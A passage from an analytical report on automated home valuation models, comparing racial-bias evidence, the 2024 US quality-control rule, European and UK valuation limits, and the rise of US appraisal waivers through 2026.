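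By contrast, Veros, a company that sells an AVM, claimed to have found no evidence of racial bias in its own product. GlobeSt's *Veros Claims No Evidence of Racial Bias in Its AVM* (2022) reports that Veros looked for a link between a neighbourhood's racial makeup and the number of homes its model overvalued or undervalued by more than 15%. Veros also tested the median error and found differences of 0.01 percentage points or less, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*.

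Veros has a commercial interest in the result, but the studies may not conflict. They tested different models in different places, and a median doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors. If 5% of homes in Black neighbourhoods had errors 70 points larger than those of similar homes elsewhere, the average error would rise by 3.5 points and the median might not change. The Urban Institute's data suggests something like this, because the error in majority-Black neighbourhoods had a standard deviation of 58 points. A lender that wants to know whether a model is equally accurate across neighbourhoods should ask for both the average and the median error.

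### How a model without race can carry a disparity

The simplest way for racial disparities to enter a model's valuations is through past prices. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 in a white neighbourhood, but buyers will pay only $360,000 for the same house in a Black one. A model that has learned from nearby sales will estimate $360,000, and when the house sells for that amount, its error is zero. At 80% LTV, the owner can borrow $288,000 instead of $320,000. Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* notes that even perfect AVM predictions of sale prices would reflect today's discrimination and the effects of redlining, the practice of marking minority neighbourhoods as too risky for loans. AVM errors are also 5.7 percentage points larger in areas with a history of redlining than for homes of the same price elsewhere.

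How a lender should respond to this is unclear. If it forecloses, it will get $360,000 for the house, so the lower figure is the right measure of its collateral. A model that valued the house at $400,000 would help the owner borrow more, but she would then owe more on a house that would still sell for $360,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers should estimate a home's "true value" instead of predicting its sale price, but nobody can observe a true value to test a model against.

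The data from Atlanta and Memphis give little support to another possible explanation, that estimates are noisier in majority-Black neighbourhoods because there are fewer comparable sales. These neighbourhoods had slightly higher turnover, and the average tract of each kind had around 200 sales in the year. But the sales in majority-Black neighbourhoods were less useful for estimating values, because more of them were distressed and home values within a neighbourhood varied more. That variation was one of the strongest predictors of error.

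Missing data on condition should also matter, since a model that assumes average condition will overvalue a run-down house. A poor exterior raised the error by 4.4 points compared with a good one, but adding the exterior rating to the analysis reduced the racial gap by only about a tenth of a point. Condition might still explain more of the gap, because the rating came from aerial photographs, which show the roof and the yard but not damp. The researchers also added the rating to their audit, not to the AVM itself, and a model that used it to estimate values might improve more.

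Borrowers' choices can add to the disparity even when a model's errors are balanced. If owners find the highest value that waiver software will accept, the average overvaluation of 8% in the earlier example doubles to 16% when the FSD rises from 10% to 20%. Owners whose homes the model undervalues have to pay for an appraisal. A less precise model therefore leads to more over-lending and more rejected values in the same neighbourhood. Tech Policy Press argues that balanced errors roughly halve the harm from undervaluation. That is reasonable for undervaluation, but overvaluation also harms some borrowers.

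### Equal errors on cheaper homes

DS News quotes an Urban Institute example in which a $15,000 difference is 15% of a $100,000 estimate and about 4% of a $400,000 one. The consequences for a loan grow with the percentage. The table assumes a typical model error of $20,000 on both houses and uses the same normal curve as before.

| | $100,000 house | $400,000 house |
|---|---|---|
| FSD | 20% | 5% |
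| Chance that a 90% loan exceeds the home's value | 31% | 2% |
| Deposit the buyer planned for an 80% loan | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Extra deposit if the valuation is $20,000 too low | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Increase in the deposit | 80% | 20% |

The buyer of the cheaper house needs the same extra $16,000, but it nearly doubles what she has to save. If the valuation is too high instead, she is much more likely to owe more than the house is worth.

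A dollar threshold exempts these loans from the appraisal requirement. With a 20% deposit, the $400,000 threshold covers houses priced up to $500,000. In the 2018 data, that price was less than one standard deviation above the average in majority-white neighbourhoods, but more than four above the average in majority-Black ones. Under the current threshold, nearly every buyer in the majority-Black neighbourhoods could therefore get a loan without an appraisal, while some buyers in the majority-white neighbourhoods could not.

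This makes sense for a bank. A $20,000 mistake costs it no more on a cheap house than on an expensive one. Even if an inspection avoided a loss of 20% of the home's value in each default, the break-even home price at a 2% chance of default would be $137,500, so the bank still would not pay $550 to inspect the $100,000 house. But that calculation leaves out the buyer, which lends some support to consumer groups' 2019 complaint that a limit based on loan size hurts minority and low-income buyers most.

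But an appraisal might not help these buyers much. Appraisals, like model estimates, are further from sale prices in the areas where models do badly, and low appraisals are more common in minority neighbourhoods. A $550 fee is 0.55% of the price of the cheaper house and 0.14% of the price of the more expensive one. A buyer who saves the fee and gets an equally uncertain valuation is better off. The case for requiring an appraiser on cheap homes depends on showing that the appraiser is more accurate there than the model. For refinancings, at least, Williamson and Palim's work suggests that the model may be more accurate.

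### The five standards of the 2024 rule

In August 2024, six federal agencies issued the AVM rule that the Dodd-Frank Act had ordered in 2010. They were the four regulators of banks and credit unions, the CFPB and FHFA. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025. According to Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), anyone who makes mortgages or packages them into securities must have policies and controls to ensure that the AVMs they use meet standards designed to:

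1. ensure that users can be highly confident in the estimates
2. guard against manipulated data
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest
4. include tests and reviews of random samples
5. comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws.

Congress wrote the first four. The agencies added the fifth, using their power under the statute to include other factors they thought appropriate.

The rule applies only when a model helps to determine the value of someone's main home, and only for certain decisions.

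| Use of the model | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A bank's evaluation for a loan below the dollar threshold | Yes |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes, but the Enterprise is responsible for the model, not the lender |
| Changing the terms of a mortgage, or cutting a home equity credit line | Yes |
| A loan on a manufactured home that is not attached to land | Yes, if it is the borrower's main home |
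| An appraiser consulting a model | No |
| Checking an appraisal or evaluation that is already complete | No |
| Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
| A loan on a second home | No |

The rule applies to independent mortgage companies, which the bank regulators' 2010 guidelines do not cover. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general share enforcement with the six agencies. Companies that build AVMs have no direct duties under the rule. Several commenters thought the duties should fall on these vendors instead of lenders, since lenders have no control over how the models are designed. The agencies answered that the statute covers lenders and issuers of securities, who can ask vendors for help.

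The exemption for checking finished appraisals is the most debatable. A lender may use a model to decide that an appraisal is too high and demand another, and if the model is wrong, the borrower can lose the loan. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover such checks so that lenders would spot discriminatory valuations. The agencies reasoned that the appraisal, not the check, determines the value.

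For waivers, the rule put the duty on the company that chooses the model, which seems right. But the borrower may never learn what the model estimated. The National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* notes that the association had asked for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to give consumers any valuation used for a waiver. The agencies said the request was outside the scope of the rule.

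### Why there is no limit on error

The rule sets no minimum accuracy for models. Each lender sets its own controls according to its size, its complexity and the risk of its loans. One lender could refuse any estimate with an FSD above 13% while another accepts an FSD of 20%, and both might comply.

Most of the roughly 50 commenters supported this approach. The agencies argued that detailed requirements would soon be out of date as models changed, would raise costs, and would not suit lenders of very different sizes. They added that the statute did not require numerical standards and that their existing guidance already covered much of the detail. A minority of commenters wanted specific requirements for testing and confidence levels. One said that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large, and suggested turning the 2010 guidelines into binding rules. The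 agencies replied that this would make the guidelines harder to update.

Another drawback of a single error limit is that its effects would have differed by race. If regulators had banned models with an average error above 20%, the AVM in the Atlanta and Memphis study would have passed in majority-white neighbourhoods, where homes were worth $329,000 on average, and failed in majority-Black ones, where they were worth $128,000. Only buyers in the majority-Black neighbourhoods would then have had to pay for appraisals.

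These arguments are much weaker against a reporting requirement. Two commenters proposed standard tests and reports, with lenders free to decide everything else. If every lender had to publish its models' errors by price range and type of neighbourhood, no borrower would lose access to a cheap valuation, and regulators would learn where the models fail. The agencies answered that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs, but this does not really explain why they rejected the proposal. The rule requires random testing, but lenders decide what to test for and do not have to publish the results.

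### The nondiscrimination standard

The fifth standard drew most of the objections. Opponents said that fair lending laws already applied to AVMs, that proven cases of bias in models were rare, and that the added cost might drive small lenders back to appraisals, especially in rural areas. The agencies agreed that the laws already applied but wanted a separate requirement for controls, partly because a single biased model can affect a very large number of homes.

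Small lenders' most convincing complaint was that they could not carry out the tests. If errors were spread as they were in Atlanta and Memphis, a lender would need about 1,300 sales in each type of neighbourhood for a gap of 3.5 percentage points to be twice its margin of statistical error. The FDIC had estimated in 2019 that a typical small bank would have 15 newly exempt loans a year. But the tests don't have to use a lender's own loans. A testing company that already checks models against hundreds of thousands of sales each quarter could report the results by neighbourhood, and the rule lets lenders rely on outside help as long as they remain responsible.

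It is less clear what a lender has to test for. Some commenters asked the agencies to specify which practices would break the law, or to release loan-level appraisal data so that outsiders could look for less discriminatory models. The agencies pointed to existing guidance and issued no more with the rule, a decision NAR criticised.

The standard narrowed in 2026, though its wording did not change. US law has recognised two main kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more without a good enough reason, such as relying on an imprecise model when an equally practical one has errors that are more even across groups. A model that contains no race variable, and no substitute for one, is unlikely to involve disparate treatment, so disparate impact was the part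 of the law most relevant to AVMs.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the two main laws behind the fifth standard. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the OCC had removed references to disparate impact from its guidance.

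Lenders still cannot safely ignore disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that liability for it remains in force under the Fair Housing Act, the other main law, which covers appraisals and home loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is also unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) lists the AVM rule as final, and no agency seems to have amended or withdrawn it by late 2026. Lenders must therefore still have controls for complying with nondiscrimination laws, but two of the agencies that would check those controls have moved away from enforcing against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination a model is most likely to cause.

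Evidence may also become harder to get. Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Fair housing advocacy*, object to the Trump administration's repeal of requirements to collect data on appraisals, and see the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which Congress had passed by then, as a chance to start again. *Will new federal law help reduce appraisal discrimination?* (WVXU, November 2026), a Cincinnati radio programme, followed up a local allegation of appraisal discrimination and discussed the law's section on appraisals, the Appraisal Modernization Act. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already hold tens of millions of appraisals, along with model values for many of the same homes. Releasing those records loan by loan, with enough protection for borrowers' privacy, would let outside researchers compare Black and white owners on the same street, which the public data do not allow.

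## Limits in Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, 2008 to 2026

Few countries besides the United States use loan size to decide whether a home needs an appraiser. Germany's rule is the closest to the US dollar threshold. Elsewhere in Europe, the limit usually depends on the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the confidence score for the model's estimate, or whether a qualified valuer (the European term for an appraiser) will take responsibility for the estimate. In 2021 regulators tightened the limit in the Netherlands by ending banks' right to rely on a model alone.

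### The first valuation in the European Union

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, at first wanted to stop banks from using statistical models to value a home when they make a loan. It thought this first valuation had to cover every internal and external feature of the property, and it worried about overvaluation. Lenders objected strongly, and Finance Norway, a lenders' association, warned that the ban would hurt Norway's digital mortgage services and give other countries less reason to develop good models.

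The EBA dropped the outright ban. In its response to comments on the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), it accepted that visiting large numbers of nearly identical homes would be expensive and that some countries already regulated automated valuation models.

The final guidelines are still strict. Open Risk Manual's *Valuation of Immovable Property Collateral* reproduces the main rule that a valuer must visit the property and assess it inside and out. For homes in "well-developed and mature property markets", a valuer may instead do a desktop valuation with a model's help. The valuer must understand the model's inputs and assumptions, approve the value and remain responsible for it. If the model's confidence is low, the valuer must use another method. The guidelines set no minimum confidence level and no maximum LTV for desktop valuations.

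A bank later asked whether photographs sent by the owner could replace a visit. The EBA answered that photographs do not count as a full visit, though a desktop valuation could still qualify under the exception.

Even if the valuer is responsible for a mistake, the bank bears the loss when the borrower defaults, unless it can recover money from someone else. The EBA had proposed a requirement on valuers' indemnity insurance, which would help pay claims against them, but removed it after commenters said this was not market practice.

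The guidelines remain in force, but lenders want them loosened. In February 2026, the EBA asked in *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) which property rules it could simplify. In its *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework*, the European Association of Co-operative Banks asked for more desktop valuations where public property registers are reliable, and for lighter monitoring of low-LTV loans. The EBA has not committed to either.

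### Revaluing homes behind existing loans

EU banks must also monitor the value of their collateral after making a loan, and models have a larger role here. *EAA Technical Note I*, from the European AVM Alliance, an association of companies that sell automated valuation models (AVMs), describes the current capital rules. Banks may use models to monitor home values and identify homes that need revaluing, provided that the models are independent of the decision to lend. The EBA's guidelines do not let a bank rely only on a model for the revaluation itself.

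This division of labour makes sense because when a bank runs a model on every home it has lent against, borrowers can't choose to use the estimate only when it is too high. This largely removes the selection effect seen in appraisal waivers, though an error shared by all the homes is still a danger.

The capital rules also limit how far a bank can raise a home's value in a boom. The *Sectoral Paper on Operationalising the Property Value* (2023) quotes draft wording that compares the new value with an average of earlier ones, with an exception for improvements that clearly add value. If a home's recorded values were €300,000, €330,000 and €360,000, their average would be €330,000, and the bank could not count the full €360,000 just because prices had risen.

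Spain separates the two stages even more strictly. According to the European Mortgage Federation and European AVM Alliance's *Joint Paper on the Use of Automated Valuation Models in Europe* (2025), Spanish banks may not base a new mortgage on a model or even on a desktop valuation, because a valuer has to inspect the inside of the home. Yet the Bank of Spain requires them to use advanced models each year to estimate losses on bad loans and foreclosed homes, and to check the results against individual valuations.

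### Germany's small-loan limit

Germany has a limit based on loan size, but only for loans that back Pfandbriefe, a type of covered bond. The bank owes the bondholders the money, and they also have a claim on a pool of mortgages if the bank fails. The valuation rules are in the *Verordnung über die Ermittlung der Beleihungswerte von Grundstücken* (2006), a regulation from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor.

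Section 24 of the regulation allows simpler valuations for small loans on homes. In October 2022, BaFin raised the limit from €400,000 to €600,000, as the Pfandbrief banks' association (vdp) had proposed (vdp, *BelWertV amendment*, 2022). Any earlier mortgages on the property count toward the limit, so a borrower cannot stay under it by splitting a large debt into several loans.

The reason for the increase was similar to that in the United States. The German banking publication Kreditwesen (2022) reported that rising prices had left fewer and fewer homes under the old limit, although the simpler rules were meant for ordinary flats and houses. It also cited the growing use of digital valuation. Here too, higher prices alone do not show that the new limit is safe.

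German bondholders have more protection than this comparison with the US threshold suggests. The regulation requires a "mortgage lending value", a cautious estimate of what the home should fetch over the long term, rather than its market value. Only the part of a loan up to 60% of that value can back Pfandbriefe. If a flat has a market value of €500,000 and a mortgage lending value of €400,000, at most €240,000 of the loan can back the bonds, which is 48% of the market value. The bank can lend more, but it must fund the rest in other ways.

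The 2022 amendment reduced this protection somewhat. pfandbrief.market's *2022 amendments to Pfandbrief Mortgage Lending Value regulation* explains that some properties' lending values had fallen below half their market values, and that the amendment was meant to bring the two closer. BaFin therefore allowed simpler valuations for larger loans while making lending values less conservative.

Since the amendment, German banks have also been able to use AVMs for these valuations. The joint paper reports that the models mostly support a valuer when a valuation must satisfy bank regulation. Inspections are still generally required, but valuers can inspect a home by video under certain conditions.

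### Why Dutch banks lost model-only valuations

Before mid-2021, a Dutch bank could value a home by model alone if the loan was no more than 90% of the home's value. These valuations cost about €30, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Borrowers liked them for refinancing or adding a small amount to their mortgage. The home's official tax value could also serve as a model valuation. Homes that the models could not value reliably still needed a visit.

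The EBA's guidelines ended this for banks. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2020), a minister confirmed that from June 30, 2021, banks could use a model's value only if a valuer had checked it. Three valuers' associations, NVM, VBO and Vastgoedpro (2021), described the change in the same way. The 90% limit did not change, so the rules were tighter only because a person now had to approve the value.

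The decision resulted from Europe-wide guidelines, issued by a body that was worried about overvaluation in general. National authorities could depart from the guidelines if they gave reasons, but the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest Dutch banks, was going to apply them. The decision does not seem to have been based on evidence that Dutch models had failed. When members of parliament asked how reliable physical and model valuations were, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that he knew of no research comparing the two. He expected a valuer's check to make model values more reliable, but said it was too early to be sure.

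The change made small loans more expensive to arrange. If a full valuation costs €500, for example, that is 2.5% of a €20,000 addition to a mortgage, compared with 0.15% for the €30 model valuation. So Dutch lenders and valuers developed a desktop valuation, in which a valuer checks the model's figure without visiting the home.

People in the Netherlands disagreed about what the valuer should do. NVB, the Dutch banks' association, read the EBA's guidelines as asking the valuer to approve or reject the model's figure, not to make a separate estimate. According to another ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, critics of an early trial by the bank ING and the data company Calcasa argued that it broke both the valuers' professional standards and the EBA's guidelines. The member of parliament who raised the matter suspected that valuers were protecting their income.

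The critics had an interest in the outcome, but their concern was reasonable. US appraisers who know the contract price tend to confirm it, and a Dutch valuer who sees the model's figure first may do the same, though with less reason to please anyone, since the figure doesn't come from a buyer and seller. But a quick, cheap check is not a full valuation, and it is unclear how many wrong figures these checks catch.

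The reform loosened the rules for some borrowers. The national mortgage guarantee, which covers lenders' losses on eligible loans, had never accepted a model's value alone. In July 2021 it began accepting desktop valuations as a faster and cheaper alternative to a full report (NHG, 2021). Its rules from January 2025 allow them for homes costing up to €450,000, normally if the model's confidence is at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 7 (NHG, *Toegestane business rules Desktop Taxatie*, 2025).

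The joint paper reports that Dutch non-bank lenders could still use model-only valuations in 2025. A planned revision of the national rules would keep the 90% maximum LTV but link each loan's limit to how certain its valuation is. This would address the main weakness of a single limit, which is that it applies equally to a flat in a uniform block and a farmhouse with no comparable sales nearby.

Some lenders were stricter than the rules required. Kifid (2024), the Dutch financial complaints body, described borrowers whose interest rate depended partly on their LTV. In early 2023, their lender, Obvion, accepted a tax value of €679,000 and cut their rate by 0.05 percentage points. Later that year, Obvion announced that it would stop accepting tax values after November and accept a desktop valuation instead.

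### Other European limits

Sweden and Norway have moved in the same direction as the Netherlands. Most Swedish banks have gone from using AVMs alone to adding a desktop valuation in most cases, according to the joint paper. Norwegian banks now ask for slightly more second opinions or physical valuations, which the paper attributes to the guidelines.

Hungary has some of the most detailed limits. A bank there can use a model for a completed flat of up to 150 square metres in or around Budapest or in another major city. At least ten properties must have sold locally in the past year, at prices that differ by no more than 30%. The total debt cannot exceed 60% of the home's estimated value. These conditions exclude many of the homes that models value badly, and the 60% limit leaves plenty of room for error on the rest.

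The joint paper is less reliable on how often a model alone determines a home's value. It comes from associations of lenders and AVM vendors, both of which gain from wider use of AVMs. Its summary lists Denmark among the countries where a model can be the "sole means" of valuation, but Danish mortgage banks need their supervisor's permission to skip an inspection, and a valuer must still approve every value.

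### How UK lenders set their own limits

UK lenders have more freedom, as the joint paper describes the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules as less specific than the EBA's. By accepted practice, a lender can use an AVM for a new loan if it has clear policies and someone in-house has independent authority over valuation and property risk. Nobody has to sign each valuation, and the lender bears the loss if the model is wrong and the borrower cannot repay.

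PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026) covered 11 of the 20 largest UK mortgage lenders. These lenders used an AVM for 23% of new loans to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022, and for 43% of their remortgages. For landlords, the figures were only 3% and 9%, because lenders also want to know the likely rent and whether the home is suitable for letting.

These lenders first exclude unusual homes by location, value, construction or type of ownership. For the rest, they set a maximum LTV based on the model's confidence and the chance that the borrower will owe more than the home is worth. Turning round the earlier formula for that chance shows how this works. If the lender accepts a chance of p, the highest LTV is:

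1 + FSD × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here FSD is the forecast standard deviation. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the normal curve with a share p below it, which is about −1.64 when p is 5% and −2.33 when p is 1%.

| FSD | Maximum LTV at a 5% chance | Maximum LTV at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 88% |
| 10% | 84% | 77% |
| 15% | 75% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 53% |

Real limits should be somewhat lower, because large errors are more common than the normal curve implies. PwC does not publish the large lenders' limits, but several smaller lenders advertise theirs. Castle Trust Bank introduced AVMs for landlords in June 2026 at up to 65% LTV, for homes worth up to £750,000 (Whalen, 2026, *Castle Trust Bank updates BTL proposition with AVM introduction*). Vida's limit is £500,000 or 75% LTV, according to MoneyAge's *Vida Homeloans integrates AVM into mortgage application process*.

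Recent changes have mostly loosened the limits. Mortgage Soup's *Landbay increases LTV and loan limits on Limited Edition AVM range* reports that Landbay, which lends to landlords, raised its maximum LTV from 65% to as much as 75%. With an FSD of 15%, that would raise the chance that a loan at the maximum exceeds the home's value from 1% to about 5%. Landbay still excludes some properties, including new homes and tall blocks, and can order a full valuation even when the model's figure passes (Landbay's *What is your criteria for Core AVM products?*).

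Shawbrook, which makes short-term "bridging" loans, accepts AVMs at up to 75% LTV on homes worth up to £2 million in London and the South East and £1 million elsewhere. It has also stopped asking for photographs of the home's condition, according to Mortgage Soup's *Shawbrook broadens AVM use to accelerate bridging completions*. This removes an inexpensive check on condition, the feature that models have the least data on. The loans can cover light refurbishment projects, where condition probably matters more than usual.

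Lenders that sell their loans to investors face a further check, because rating agencies often reduce AVM values before they calculate LTV. A 5% reduction, for instance, would raise an 80% LTV to about 84%, so the lender may have to give investors more protection.

Like the UK, Canada and Australia largely let lenders choose the valuation method. Their supervisors expect more thorough valuations for riskier loans but set no national LTV limit for using valuation models. Canada's federally regulated lenders must insure mortgages above 80% LTV, and the government backs that insurance, so insurers and ultimately taxpayers bear much of the risk of overvaluation on the loans where borrowers have the least equity.

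### Comparing the limits

| Where | What sets the limit | Present limit | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, loans backing Pfandbriefe | Loan size, including earlier mortgages | €600,000 for a simpler valuation | Looser, 2022 |
| Netherlands, banks | LTV and a valuer's approval | 90%, with a desktop valuation | Tighter, 2021 |
| Netherlands, guaranteed loans | Home price and model confidence | €450,000 and normally at least 5 out of 7 (2025 rules) | Looser, 2021, when desktop valuations were first accepted |
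| UK, three smaller lenders that lend to landlords | LTV and home value | 65% to 75% | Looser at Landbay; new at Castle Trust and Vida |

A higher limit in one country does not mean that its regulators or lenders accept more risk. The co-operative banks point out that in many EU countries, a lender can pursue a borrower's other assets and income if the sale of the home does not repay the loan. Some US states restrict this. In the earlier example of a house overvalued at $400,000, the sale left the lender $14,000 short. If the lender can recover that from the borrower, the borrower bears most of the cost of the overvaluation. Low losses at European banks may therefore reflect their power to collect debts more than the quality of their valuations.

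Losses are also hard to compare within the EU. Banks have to report losses on property loans, but the EBA acknowledges that the reporting rules do not define "losses" precisely. When a borrower defaults, a bank could count the loss it expects then, or wait until it sells the home, perhaps years later. The EBA doubts that the figures have much predictive value.

Countries also measure model error differently. Dutch and Norwegian testers compare models with sale prices, while UK testers have traditionally used surveyors' valuations, partly because sale prices are public and a vendor could look them up before a test. If surveyors tend to confirm the agreed price, a UK model can score well by repeating their errors.

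## Higher loan-to-value limits and proposals for more automation, 2021 to 2026

The US loosened its limits while Dutch banks were losing the right to rely on a model alone. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (the Enterprises) made desktop appraisals permanent and then extended appraisal waivers to buyers with deposits of only 10%. By 2026, the White House was promoting AI valuation tools, and banks wanted the $400,000 threshold raised again.

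### Desktop appraisals and the missing records

From March 2020 to May 2021, FHFA had the Enterprises accept desktop appraisals so that appraisers could stay out of people's homes during the pandemic. In October 2021, FHFA announced that desktop appraisals would return permanently for some purchase loans, and the Enterprises added them to their rules in March 2022. They set a limit of 90% LTV, with some exceptions, and allowed only one-unit homes. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Did Not Document Reviews of Desktop Appraisal Reports* (2023) lists the agency's reasons, including lower costs for borrowers and too few appraisers.

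Freddie Mac applied the 90% limit to the sale price alone. If a buyer borrowed $360,000 for a $400,000 house and the desktop appraisal came in at $380,000, her LTV on the appraised value was about 95%, but Freddie Mac would still take the loan as long as the amount didn't increase. Fannie Mae used the lower of the price and the appraisal. Freddie Mac's method gives an appraiser less reason to confirm the contract price, but it also allows more loans on overpriced homes.

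From July 2022, the Enterprises had to send FHFA quarterly reports on desktop appraisals, including loan volumes and the results of quality checks. FHFA's analysts told the inspector general's auditors that they read the reports and discussed them with the Enterprises, but there were no records of this. FHFA's review procedure required a written summary of trends and concerns, but officials said it did not cover these reports, partly because desktop appraisals were used for less than 1% of the Enterprises' loans. FHFA agreed to add the reports to its monitoring list and to document its reviews by June 30, 2024.

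Desktop appraisals were used for under 1% of loans, so the Enterprises could find out whether the method worked without risking much harm. Written reviews would have given FHFA something to consult before it loosened other limits. Fannie Mae announced the next increase, a higher limit for waivers, in October 2024, less than four months after FHFA's deadline, according to the actuarial firm Milliman.

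### Waivers for buyers with small deposits

Since early 2025, both Enterprises have considered waivers on purchases at up to 90% LTV, up from 80%. Fannie Mae ties its change to a January software release, while Milliman dates both companies' changes to March. Fannie Mae will go up to the loan programme's limit, which can be 97%, if a trained visitor records the home's features and condition. It offers the same 97% limit, also with a compulsory visit, to buyers at or below the local median income in rural areas that FHFA considers high-needs. Models tend to do worst in rural markets, so the visit is probably most useful there.

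FHFA had been pushing the Enterprises to modernize appraisals since 2018, and it said in 2022 that its aims were efficiency and fairer valuations. Fannie Mae says that adding a visit to the home extends the savings to more borrowers. FHFA does not appear to have published an estimate of how the higher limits would affect losses.

With a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10%, the earlier formula gives a 2% chance that the loan exceeds the home's true value at 80% LTV, 16% at 90% and 38% at 97%. If a visit to the home halved the model's error, the chance at 97% would still be 27%. A visit can reveal a leaking roof, but a 3% deposit is too small to absorb an ordinary valuation error.

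Mortgage insurance makes the higher limits easier to defend, because the Enterprises normally require it above 80% LTV. Suppose a buyer borrows $360,000 for a $400,000 house that is worth only $340,000. If she defaults and the sale nets $306,000, the shortfall is $54,000. Insurance that covers losses up to 25% of the loan, or $90,000, would pay all of it. The insurer therefore has a much stronger reason to care about the valuation than a lender that sells an 80% loan with a waiver, and the insurer can block a waiver by requiring an appraisal.

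Mortgage insurers offer less protection when many loans share the same error. They insure little besides mortgages, so a fall in house prices affects all their business at once, and after 2008 some could not pay their claims in full. The insurance also doesn't protect the buyer, who in this example has lost her $40,000 deposit.

### How many loans now skip the appraisal

The share of Enterprise loans with a waiver was 16% in June 2025, according to American Enterprise Institute (AEI) figures in the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Waiver Rates in a Post-Pandemic World* (2025). It had risen to about 23% by October. Working RE's *2026 Market Update*, written for appraisers, argued that the October figure did not show waivers "accelerating unchecked", because nearly half of loans had one at the 2021 peak. The share rose to 26% in February 2026 and 28% in March.

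Much of this growth came from refinancing. The table shows AEI's figures for February, from the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026).

| Share of loans with a waiver, February 2026 | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 19.9% | 11.4% |
| Refinancing with no cash taken out | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| Cash-out refinancing | 27.3% | 20.5% |

Mortgage rates had been falling since mid-2025, which led more owners to refinance. AEI attributed the March increase partly to this shift toward refinancing and partly to more waivers within each type of loan. In September 2025, 16.5% of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.9% of Fannie Mae's had a waiver, according to the Appraisal Institute (2025). Over the next five months, the share rose at Freddie Mac and fell slightly at Fannie Mae.

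Fannie Mae's total doesn't show that waivers have shifted towards riskier purchases. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) reports that about 9% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans between 80% and 90% LTV had a waiver in March 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. That share is still low compared with July 2024, when roughly 40% of Enterprise purchase loans just under the old 80% limit had one. This may be because Fannie Mae's software offers waivers less often to buyers with small deposits, or because insurers are asking for appraisals.

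In Fannie Mae's *Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results Webcast* (2026), executives said that more than 76,000 households had saved on appraisal costs in the second quarter. The company financed about 318,000 home loans that quarter, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter* (2026), so about 24% skipped the appraisal. The share seems to have fallen, because the 24% includes loans with property data collection, while Fannie Mae's March figure of 25% covers waivers alone. It probably fell because purchases rose by a third in dollar terms while refinancing shrank. *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year* (Once, 2026) reports that in October executives expected refinancing to keep falling, which would probably lower the share further even without tighter rules.

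### What the executive order asks for

Section 6 of the White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, the executive order of March 13, 2026, covers appraisals. In it, the President told the bank regulators, the CFPB and FHFA to consider:

- changing appraisal rules to expand the use of alternative valuation models, desktop and hybrid appraisals, and AI valuation tools
- simplifying the qualifications for appraisers
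- reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk transactions, and setting clear timelines for appraisals.

The order only requires the agencies to consider these changes, within the limits of existing law. It contains no dollar figure, maximum LTV or standard of accuracy for an AI tool. It gives refinancing at a low LTV and loans with small balances as examples of low-risk transactions, and a purchase at 90% LTV matches neither. Both examples fit the break-even rule for inspections fairly well, since a small loan puts little money at risk and a large equity stake absorbs most valuation errors.

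Section 3 of the order could also make the results harder to study, because it directs the CFPB to consider exempting more small banks from reporting their mortgages under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Bank regulators relied on loan-level data in 2019 to estimate how many loans a $400,000 threshold would exempt, and those data already left out some small rural lenders.

Lenders responded quickly. On May 15, trade groups asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development to align the appraisal rules for two government loan programmes with those of the Enterprises, according to ICBA's *Joint Letter to HUD on Appraisal Requirements* (2026). Two weeks later, eight groups representing banks, credit unions, mortgage companies and brokers wrote to FHFA in support of the order's appraisal goals, as Dodd Frank Update's *Trade groups urge FHFA to streamline appraisal requirements* (2026) reports.

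In the FHFA letter, the groups also asked that borrowers, agents and loan officers be allowed to submit authenticated photographs of the house through secure portals, according to America's Credit Unions' *Ongoing pursuit of updating appraisal requirements*. Authentication can prove when and where someone took a photograph, but not whether they left out a defect such as a damp wall. All three have a reason to do so, since they have an interest in the loan going through.

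### The request for $625,000

On August 3, 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Housing Policy Council and the Independent Community Bankers of America asked bank regulators for a $625,000 threshold, indexed to house prices.

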